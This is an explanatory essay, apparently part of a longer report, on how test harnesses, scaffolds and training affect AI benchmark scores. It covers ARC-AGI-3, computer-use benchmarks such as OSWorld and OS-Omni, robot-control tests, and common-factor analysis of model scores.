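A game nobody has seen before is a good test of general ability because the player can't rely on memorized solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, made ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games for AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one setup and 98.0% in another, with the same weights and reasoning effort.

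### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block one another.

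Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people finished. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level completed, it is roughly:

> level score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the model takes)²

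The human baseline is the number of actions taken by a fairly good first-time player, such as the third best of five who finished the level. If that person needs 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. Later levels count more, so a model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in as many actions as the human, would score 6.7%.

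At launch in March 2026, the leading models all scored under 1%. The first levels are deliberately easy, so scores this low mean the models either failed even those levels or took far too many actions.

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. To rank models, ARC Prize tests them on 55 semi-private games through their APIs, the interfaces that let other software call a model. It keeps another 55 games fully private for its annual competition.

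ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why two later models did no better. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, carried it into the second level and never recovered. In another game, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but it kept abandoning this idea to compare the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

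### The Duke scaffold

Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds for three of the public games. A team at Duke University built one that let a model run Python code to search its record of past moves and grids, so it didn't have to keep them all in its context window. With this scaffold, a model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

ARC Prize then tried the scaffolds on the rest of the public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without Duke's scaffold.

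ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the grids and use the controls, since Opus 4.6 had to do both to reach 97.1%. It also concluded that success with such scaffolds doesn't carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't, but the two results support this only weakly. The designers worked on ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87 was apparently as new to them as BP35, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called TR87 a known environment. If TR87 was new to them, the scaffold carried over to one new game and failed on another. In that case, the designers also couldn't have written TR87's rules into the scaffold, so Opus 4.6 must have worked them out itself, with the help of the code and the searchable record.

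More broadly, ARC Prize kept scaffolds out of its main ranking because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who prepare software for the test. To illustrate the difference, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Developers can also fit software to the test in a less obvious way, by supplying strategies that help with any ARC-AGI-3 game but with nothing else. People solve the games without a briefing or tools, and ARC Prize argued that a generally intelligent system should too. It lists results with scaffolds on a separate community leaderboard, where teams report their own scores.

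### Two settings and a threefold rise

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished much longer video games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the low score to two features of the official setup.

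First, the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them. Second, the setup dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell there was room for about 40 grids, while one of the harder levels takes a person about 50 actions.

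OpenAI changed both features with general settings in its API. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning from earlier moves available to the model. *Compaction* summarizes a history that has grown too long, instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

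The model also produced only about a sixth as much output, including its reasoning, so it didn't gain by thinking longer. The settings didn't supply outside information either, since they preserved only the model's own observations and reasoning. This makes the result unusually clear evidence that the settings released ability the model already had.

However, the testers had imposed the limit themselves. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and ChatGPT and Codex already used both. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a test can badly understate what a model can do. It gives much less reason to expect a similar jump from removing any limits that remain in the products people use.

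Better memory also wouldn't fix every failure that ARC Prize found. GPT-5.5 tended to abandon good ideas, as would be expected if it forgot why it had them, but Opus 4.7 held on to a wrong idea for too long.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores come from a standard setup without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons between companies fair. This setup does allow a kind of memory, because it carries the model's whole visible reply forward to the next turn. GPT-5.6 Sol could have written its plans in those replies, and knowing what to write down is a useful skill. But the people who set the human baseline didn't have to write anything down to remember their thinking from one move earlier.

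Chollet then accepted most of OpenAI's case. He ruled out scaffolds that were built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any API user can turn on, as long as they weren't developed for this benchmark. He acknowledged that companies would use different settings, but thought this acceptable if everyone clearly reported their settings and costs.

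The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 was less sound. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a verified score of 30.2%, and ARC Prize uses the semi-private games for its verified ranking. OpenAI's 38.3% was on the public games. It isn't clear which set is harder. In April ARC Prize described the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games. Mixing scores from the two sets also exaggerates the effect of the settings, because the rise from 7.8% to 38.3% appears fivefold, while the increase on the same games was threefold.

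### Separating the setup from the model

ARC Prize now reports two scores, one for each of two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. Neither gives the model additional tools by default. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, compares the two harnesses on the semi-private games at every level of reasoning effort.

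| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best score from each column, so the two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Each score comes from a single run, which may partly explain why the score in the standard setup was higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning.

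TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning beat the standard setup with maximum reasoning by 34 points. This is surprising if retained reasoning helps most, because a model with reasoning turned off should have little of it to retain. With reasoning off, the benefit may come mainly from keeping a better record of the game. Testing retained reasoning and compaction separately would settle this, but both OpenAI and ARC Prize published scores only for the two together.

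The adapter runs were also cheaper. The best one cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Where both setups solved a game at the same reasoning level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, extra output can't explain the gain.

Results for later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* lists a score of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but that is too high to be the model's standard score.

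| Model | Games | Standard | With the developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Verified ranking | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Verified ranking | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Verified ranking | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Zvi Mowshowitz put Fable 5.2's standard score slightly lower in November, at 79%. It scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup on either figure, but Astra leads in the last column, where scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the best models.

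TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which credits the newer model with everything the adapter contributed. The newer model accounts for most of the 92-point difference, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. If the change of model is measured first, in the standard setup, the newer model accounts for 55 points and the adapter for 37. If the settings are measured first, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 38% on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings, as it did on the public ones, the settings account for 30 points and the newer model for 62.

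Part of that improvement was in note-taking. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves remained. In one game, it wrote its plan as a sequence of mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, with a target length for each. A model that writes such notes loses less when the setup discards its private reasoning.

The model's share may not all be general ability. A developer can train a model on thousands of generated games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and keeping the test games secret doesn't prevent this. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct color code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. ARC Prize hasn't reported such evidence about GPT-6 Astra. It regards that model's result as meaningful progress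 toward generalization, though not as proof of general intelligence.

### Pokémon and other commercial games

OpenAI suspected the official setup partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed, a long role-playing game, in a public stream. The model used a "vision-only" scaffold, meaning it worked from pictures of the screen. According to Strands Agents, whose developers make software for building agents, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished the same game with a minimal scaffold of this kind.

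A scaffold for Pokémon can do much of the playing if it supplies a map, reads the character's position from the game's memory or includes a program that finds routes. With a vision-only scaffold, the model has to read its surroundings from the screen. Two 2026 models finished the game with vision-only scaffolds, so they didn't need maps or positions supplied as data, though they may have had notes or summaries of earlier play. Measuring how much each aid helps would require running the same model with and without it, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra's memory.

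Pokémon is also much more familiar than an ARC-AGI-3 game. FireRed came out in 2004, and the web has many guides to it, so a model can know the goal, the rules and much of the route before its first move. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have succeeded at Pokémon and failed at ARC-AGI-3 because it lacked memory in the ARC-AGI-3 test, as OpenAI believed, or because it had no guides to those games. The rise to 38.3% after OpenAI restored the memory shows that memory mattered, but the model was still far from a perfect score.

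Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended, is a better example for OpenAI. Ethan Mollick showed the model, running in Codex, beating a randomized daily challenge. But the model could have read about the original Slay the Spire, and the sequel's cards come with written explanations, whereas ARC-AGI-3 provides none.

### General settings and software made for the test

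Chollet's rule handles the extreme cases well. Replaying human moves measures nothing about a model, and compaction is an ordinary feature that OpenAI built for long conversations. Scaffolds between these extremes are harder to classify, because a team can build general software for one test.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, software that has the model write down a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the standard setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Schema therefore added 57 points to the score achieved with memory alone.

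Some of those points came from favorable conditions. Zeng and colleagues ran every game scoring below 80 a second time with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Moves tried inside the program don't count as actions, so a model can search many plans without lowering its score. The designers could also study the public games.

Chollet's rule excludes Schema because its designers made it for ARC-AGI-3, regardless of how widely its procedure helps. Writing down a theory, testing it and planning with it is useful far beyond these games. The scaffold adds this procedure and exact computation, much as breadth-first search did in the graph example, but the model still has to discover the rules of each game.

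Strands Agents is software that customers already use to build agents. Its developers ran Claude Opus 5 in it and reported a score of 99.95%. This seems to meet Chollet's condition that a setting should be general and available to everyone, depending on how much they adapted the software to the games. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches ARC Prize's semi-private score, but outside teams can normally play only the public games, so the 70-point rise may again compare scores from two different sets of games. Both companies were promoting their own software.

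ARC Prize predicted in April that developers would build the best general ideas from outside scaffolds into their products, just as chain of thought went from a prompting technique to part of OpenAI's o1. So a method that counts as outside help one year may be an ordinary API setting the next, even though it helps the model in the same way.

Chollet's rule is therefore sensible for a ranking, because it keeps out hidden answers while letting a model keep its normal memory. To find out whether a scaffold is fitted to a test, researchers need to try it on something new, which the ARC Prize competition partly does. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the first 2026 milestone prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much like the Duke scaffold. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The competition uses the fully private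 games, so software made for this benchmark can work on games its makers have never seen. It is still unclear whether that software, or the scaffolds that models revised for themselves while playing ARC-AGI-3, would also help with an unfamiliar task that isn't a grid game.

Stronger models have made it less important to the dispute whether people supply a procedure like Schema's. When GPT-6 Astra had a code sandbox, it built its own tools, including a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' movements. But with its memory intact, it solved nearly all the semi-private games without running any code, so it no longer needed people to supply such a procedure. It still needed the memory, and its best score fell by more than a third in the standard setup.

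## Computer use as a test of interface access

Office work mostly happens in programs that people operate with a screen, mouse and keyboard. In early 2024 a chatbot could explain how to fill a column in a spreadsheet, but it had no way to open the file and do it. Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness that models would go from using single tools to using the whole computer "in one fell swoop", and he thought this step the most straightforward of those still to come.

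Of the limits in the essay, the lack of computer use is the most literally about access. If GPT-4 lacked only a screen and a mouse, giving it both should have brought out its office skills at once, in any program and on any operating system. If models instead needed a lot of practice, separately on each system, then training supplied much of the skill.

### A loop of screenshots and clicks

A computer-use agent works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model together with the task. The model writes the next command, such as a click 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The program carries out the command, waits for the screen to change and takes another screenshot. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or until it reaches a step limit.

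*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this loop, with 369 tasks on a Linux desktop that use common programs, such as those for browsing, email, spreadsheets and image editing. A script inspects the computer afterwards, for instance by reading the saved spreadsheet, so any route to the right result counts. Thirty of the tasks ask for something impossible, and the right response is to report this. Computer science students who had never used the software completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of under two minutes per task.

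The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks using only the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, fields and windows on the screen and their positions. No model that worked from screenshots alone completed more than 5.80%.

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also had the accessibility tree. Trouble locating things on the screen therefore more than halved its success rate. But it still failed 88% of the tasks when the tree gave it the position of every button in text. Xie and colleagues found that agents repeated the same action, handled unexpected windows poorly and had little knowledge of how particular programs worked. The test conditions also caused some of the difficulty. An agent had at most 15 steps and received only its last three observations, and in some experiments a longer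 history or a sharper image raised the score by as much as 100%.

So poor access to the screen did limit GPT-4 in 2024, but better access would still have left it far from a competent office worker.

### From 12% to the mid-80s

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks using only screenshots, about twice the score of the next-best model limited to screenshots. Less than two years later, the leading models scored above 80%.

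| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision | Original tasks, screenshots | 5.80% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | Original tasks, text description of the screen | 12.24% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original tasks, screenshots | 14.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Corrected tasks | 83.5% |
| September 2026 | Best of four models, according to their developers | Corrected tasks | 86.1% |
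| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 selected tasks, with partial credit | 91.6% |

The test also changed over this period. The *OSWorld* page of XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, describes a July 2025 overhaul that fixed faulty tasks and produced OSWorld-Verified. According to Epoch AI's detailed review, the overhaul altered most of the instructions and scoring scripts, and the lab later changed another 10% of the instructions. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from fixing broken tasks. The students' 72.36% predates the corrections, and they would probably do better on the corrected tasks. On OSWorld, models now likely outperform people who don't know the software, but the margin is uncertain.

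Agents also got better working conditions, and *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such conditions matter when the model stays the same. It used 50 tasks chosen to represent the whole of OSWorld. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium increased its score from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, the model often repeated actions that had already failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. Moving GPT-5.6 Luna from a bare connection into OpenAI's Codex scaffold raised its score from 61.8% to 75.6% at low effort, but at medium effort it scored 8 points lower in Codex than with the bare connection. Letting GPT-6 Astra send several actions at once made it about 30% faster without changing its score.

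The largest of these effects is 24 points, about a third of the 71-point rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.8. This is only a rough guide to how much of the rise came from changed settings. The effects of several settings may add up, and a setting that helps a 2026 model might have done nothing for GPT-4, which had no training in long reasoning. Measuring the share properly would require running a 2024 model under 2026 conditions. But settings probably don't explain most of the rise, because GPT-4 often failed even when it had the location of everything on the screen.

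### What OSWorld measures

A high score on OSWorld is also weaker evidence of skill with a mouse than it appears. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short Python programs. One task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can find the file and edit it with a few lines of code. Epoch AI saw models download packages for editing spreadsheets even when they had no code tool.

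Taking this route is sensible, and an employer would rarely object, but it means that progress in programming can raise the score without any progress in operating a graphical interface. This can explain only part of the result, however. If Epoch AI's proportions still hold for the corrected version, Claude Opus 4.8 must have solved at least 70% of the tasks that depend on the interface to score 83.5%, even if it solved all of the 45% that can largely avoid it.

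Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found serious errors in about 10% of them. Some scripts compared the result with a wrong answer, while others accepted almost anything. In one task, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click on, and the script accepts any reduction in size, even to an unreadable 10%. Many other instructions were ambiguous, so the hardest part was guessing what the user meant. Because of these flaws, small differences between scores near 90% mean very little.

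The tasks are also short. Most take fewer than ten actions, and a typical one is to fill the background of an open image with green. A drop-in worker would have to do many such tasks in sequence while remembering what they were for.

### Tasks that take people an hour and a half

XLANG Lab's successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a tutorial, works out the correct amount from messy receipts, and checks it against email and bank records. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent has to ask a simulated user about an inconsistency in the records.

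Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks within 500 steps, and GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. With partial credit, Claude scored 54.8%, which means it averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete. A claim form that is 43% right may save someone some typing, but a person still has to find the errors.

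According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents were good at individual actions such as clicking, but they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. Less than 7% of their effort went to finding and repairing their own mistakes. The same Claude model completed four-fifths of the short tasks and one-fifth of the long ones, using a screen and a mouse in both cases, so access to a computer was no longer its main limit.

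Aschenbrenner had partly anticipated this. He wrote that models would make the most of a computer on longer work only once they could also use much more computation while answering. Tests by Aggarwal and colleagues support him. Raising Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning effort from low to medium left its OSWorld score at 91.6%, but raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9% on tasks from OSWorld 2.0. High effort added only another 0.2 points on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

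Newer models do better on long tasks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9%, including partial credit, on 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. Claude's score with partial credit was 54.8%, but the two are only loosely comparable because the 52 tasks were a selection. GPT-6 Astra must have completed less than 76.9% of the tasks in full, possibly much less.

### Macs and phones

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can use one operating system can also manage another, as people usually can after some trial and error. Its 300 tasks cover Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, with 48 for each and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. People need an average of about 68 steps per task, compared with 15 for OSWorld. The agents worked from screenshots alone.

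Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model, scoring 68.5% overall compared with 77.3% for people. It did better than people on Linux, as did GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. But no model scored above 54.2% on macOS or 41.7% on iOS, 25.6 and 33.5 points below people. With 48 tasks per system, those gaps are about 12 and 16 tasks, probably too many to be due to chance.

The most obvious explanation is that models have practised less on Apple's systems. OSWorld, the benchmark developers have cited most, runs on Linux. macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware, which makes it harder to run thousands of practice sessions in a data center. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares six public collections of practice tasks for computer-use agents. Together they contain about 59,000 tasks, fewer than 2% of them for phones. The large developers don't publish their own collections, so this is only a hint about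 what the leading models practised on.

Interface differences may explain part of the gap on phones. Shen and colleagues point out that changing a calendar entry on a phone may involve spinning wheels to pick a date and typing on a keyboard that covers part of the screen. Such differences don't explain the gap on macOS, whose windows, menus and mouse pointer are much like those of Linux.

The tasks may also differ in difficulty for models, even though people found them about equally hard. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 programs, including imitations of a bank, a shop and a spreadsheet, and 60% of the tasks use them. Nine of these programs run in a browser on Linux, and a web page may be easier for a model to operate than a native Mac program. The other nine cover shopping, banking and similar services on more than one platform. Comparing the same task in the same program across platforms would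 better show how much the operating system matters.

An experiment that Epoch AI cites in its review supports the practice explanation. Researchers trained models on examples from one operating system or from two. Adding examples from a second system improved performance on the first, so some skill carried over. But a model trained only on one system did worse on a second system than a model trained on the second.

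The work of Aggarwal and colleagues shows a smaller sign of the same dependence. A screenshot normally arrives two or three seconds after an action, when a menu has had time to open. They cut the delay to a few hundredths of a second or less, expecting GPT-6 Astra to finish sooner, but it took 99 seconds per task instead of 90. After choosing Save As, for example, it received a screenshot without the dialog box and requested another almost six seconds later, whereas a person would have looked again after a moment. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training at different speeds.

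If practice explains the gap on Apple's systems, the gap may not last, since developers can buy the hardware and train on it. But the gap still counts against the idea that models would learn to use computers all at once. By late 2026 the best models were better than people on the system most tests had used, but they still had to learn the others.

### Where the skill came from

Anthropic's account from October 2024 is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's side. Its researchers trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. They were surprised by how quickly the model could then use other software. It could turn a written request into a series of steps, and it corrected itself when it met an obstacle. Anthropic concluded that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply its existing skills and doesn't fundamentally increase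 them.

Practice on a calculator can't have taught Claude how a browser or a spreadsheet works. Claude must have known that from pretraining or other training, and the practice, in the terms used here, released it. But Claude also had to learn to work out how many pixels to move the cursor to click in the right place, and Anthropic called training in this critical. Developing computer use also took "a great deal of trial and error", which is hard to reconcile with calling it the most straightforward step.

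Anthropic named a few of the programs but did not say how many examples it used, and learning from a hundred sessions with a calculator would be a very different result from learning from a million. The model's wider skill was also limited at that point, since it still failed 85% of OSWorld tasks.

Later developers relied on far more practice. Wang and colleagues built 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 16 of them desktop programs and 94 imitations of web applications. Experts need hours to make each such task by hand, so AI agents make them instead. One agent sets up the computer's starting state and an example of the finished result. Another writes the scoring program from the task description, without access to the first agent's code, so that scores depend on the result rather than one particular way of reaching it. A strong model then attempts the tasks to weed out impossible ones. Gym-Anything,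 another 2026 collection, has more environments (193) but fewer tasks (7,277), and uses an AI model to judge the results.

Wang and colleagues first trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on records of successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used part of their collection to train them further by reinforcement learning. They tested both versions on OSWorld-Verified and on WebArena, a benchmark of websites that don't appear in the training set.

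| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Gain | WebArena | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (35 billion parameters) | 54.5% → 62.1% | 7.6 | 40.8% → 44.5% | 3.7 |
| Larger (397 billion parameters) | 62.2% → 72.6% | 10.4 | 54.0% → 56.0% | 2.0 |

About half of the smaller model's gain and a fifth of the larger model's therefore carried over to unfamiliar websites. These fractions are rough because the two benchmarks have different tasks, and each model was trained only once. Still, if practice had mostly removed a general obstacle to using computers, the gains on the two benchmarks should have been more alike. The training included desktop programs of the same kinds as OSWorld's, and the gains in the spreadsheet program and the code editor were among the largest.

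The smaller model did better after training on 12,000 tasks than after 3,000 or 1,400, and its scores hadn't leveled off. But in the password experiments, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of a hidden skill. This difference also suggests that much of the practice taught the model something new, although reinforcement learning can need many attempts just to make an existing skill reliable.

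Wang and colleagues argue that variety matters separately from quantity. They trained three copies of the smaller model to imitate recorded successes. Spreading 3,000 recordings over 80 environments instead of 10 brought a modest improvement, and doubling the recordings to 6,000 in the same 80 environments brought a larger one. They conclude that quantity can't replace variety, but testing this would require 6,000 recordings from 10 environments, which they didn't try. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a paper on training environments in which agents combine clicking with programming, makes a more cautious claim. It describes its results on other benchmarks as "initial evidence" that the skills extend beyond its own tasks.

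*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) attributes the progress since 2024 to three kinds of training or engineering. Developers first trained models to locate things on a screen, using examples produced automatically from software that reports where its own buttons are. Then they built environments for reinforcement learning, and finally they worked on speed. Early agents needed numbered labels drawn over the screen, or a separate model to find the right spot, but current ones write the coordinates as text.

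Their own experiments directly tested whether the interface still holds models back. Gemini models did the same four kinds of task through a graphical interface and through text commands. The two versions scored within four points of each other, and the graphical one was ahead in two of the four. Working through a screen put Gemini at almost no disadvantage in these tests, whereas GPT-4V's score had more than doubled in 2024 when it received the screen's contents as text.

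Computer use in 2026 therefore combines knowledge of software, which models mostly had already, with skill at reading screens and clicking, which took extensive training to add. Aschenbrenner was right that developers would manage it within a few years, but enabling it was less simple than he suggested. Performance also varies across operating systems, which suggests that some of the skill is still specific to the conditions in which models were trained.

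### Robots as an unfamiliar interface

Few people expected a language model to control a robot well without special training. Situational Awareness said robotics might take longer than office work, and Aschenbrenner told Patel that robotics lacked the head start from pretraining. Robots are therefore a useful test of how far the general skill extends.

Aggarwal and Welleck turned physical tasks into software. They wrote programs that show a scene on the screen and provide buttons for moving around or selecting objects, and they entered the same Gemini-based agent in four competitions, none of which involved gripping anything. The agent came first in marking the parts of a 3D scene that someone would need to touch, such as a drawer handle, and second in following objects through a video. It came third and sixth in two navigation competitions. Only the software changed between competitions,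 but it performed substantial parts of the tasks itself. In the competition the agent won, for example, the software used specialized models to outline the object after the agent clicked on it.

Handling objects with robot arms is more demanding. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot with two arms and a mobile base through 510 episodes of 26 tasks, such as preparing food and assembling parts. The model received ordinary camera images and the robot's position, but no depth measurements. It wrote a series of target positions for the grippers and the base, software moved the robot through them, and the model then received new images.

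| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 46.7% |
| Short tasks | 73.2% |
| Long tasks | 27.3% |
| Tabletop tasks, with the base fixed | 20.0% |
| High-precision tasks | 11.3% |

Yao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no robot training, but it did better overall than π0.5, a well-known model built for robots, which scored 41.4% after training on 6,600 demonstrations from the same benchmark. The best specialized model reached 55.3%. On short tasks, GPT-6 Astra beat all eight specialized models, and its success rate varied least when the objects, backgrounds or wording were new. It also completed a new combination of instructions that both specialized models tested on it failed.

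The result is strong evidence that abilities from general training extend to an interface very different from a chat window, but it isn't purely a case of releasing existing ability. The model received an illustrated description of each task, which another copy of GPT-6 Astra had prepared from one recorded demonstration. The prompt also contained practical routines from the researchers, such as lifting an object by a centimeter to check the grip. These aids supplied information that the model might not have worked out alone, some of it specific to the task.

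GPT-6 Astra's difficulties with precise work resemble those of GPT-4V with a screen. Astra had to judge from flat images how two surfaces would meet, and it moved the robot a long way between images. Depth measurements, more frequent images and training might help. Yao and colleagues also let the model hand over control to a specialized robot model and take it back. Success rose to 53.0% with π0.5 as the helper and to 56.0% with the stronger InternW0-Δ, above either partner alone. High-precision tasks remained unsolved because neither partner could do them. The handovers also caused failures, because Astra often did not keep the gripper closed when it took back control, and the robot dropped what it was holding.

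## Statistical patterns across many models

The best models of 2026 operate Linux better than people do, but not macOS or iOS, so they don't become equally good at everything at once. Their ability could still be general in a looser sense if the models that do best on one kind of task also tend to do best on others and gain most from a new aid. A model's scores without the aid would then predict how much the aid helps. Researchers can check this because testers have run hundreds of models on many of the same benchmarks.

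### Extracting a common factor

An invented table shows the method. Four models have scores on three benchmarks, and the mean of each benchmark is 50.

| Model | Math | Coding | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. Here the best weights are equal, so the first component amounts to the average in the last column. Subtracting 50 from every score, squaring the results and adding them up gives 6,800. Doing the same with each score replaced by its model's average gives 6,000, so the average captures 88% of the variation. A second component, the difference between math and coding, captures the remaining 12%. A and D score 20 points higher in math than in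 coding, while B and C score 20 points higher in coding.

When the first component is large, one number per model describes most of the variation in the table but doesn't explain it. Model D's developer may have improved a single ability that helps with all three subjects, or may have bought three separate sets of training data. Psychologists have argued about the same question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation in human tests. Some psychologists accept the pattern but deny that a single ability causes it.

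### Predicting the benefit of an aid

The first large test of such predictions for language models came from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, math, coding, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. They then used those three numbers to predict scores on other tasks:

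> score = σ(b₁ × component 1 + b₂ × component 2 + b₃ × component 3 + a)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights from 47 weaker models and tested the predictions on 30 models trained with more computing power.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" predicts how much a model gains from chain of thought, using a few components that summarize its scores on other benchmarks. It fits one curve to weak models' direct answers on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and another to their answers with written steps. Both curves predicted the scores of stronger models well, and better than training compute did. The published formulas imply that written steps raise a model equivalent to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from about 6% to 17%, and one equivalent to the 70-billion-parameter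 version from about 17% to 61%. Taking a majority vote over five chains adds only another 1 point for the smaller model and 5 for the larger.

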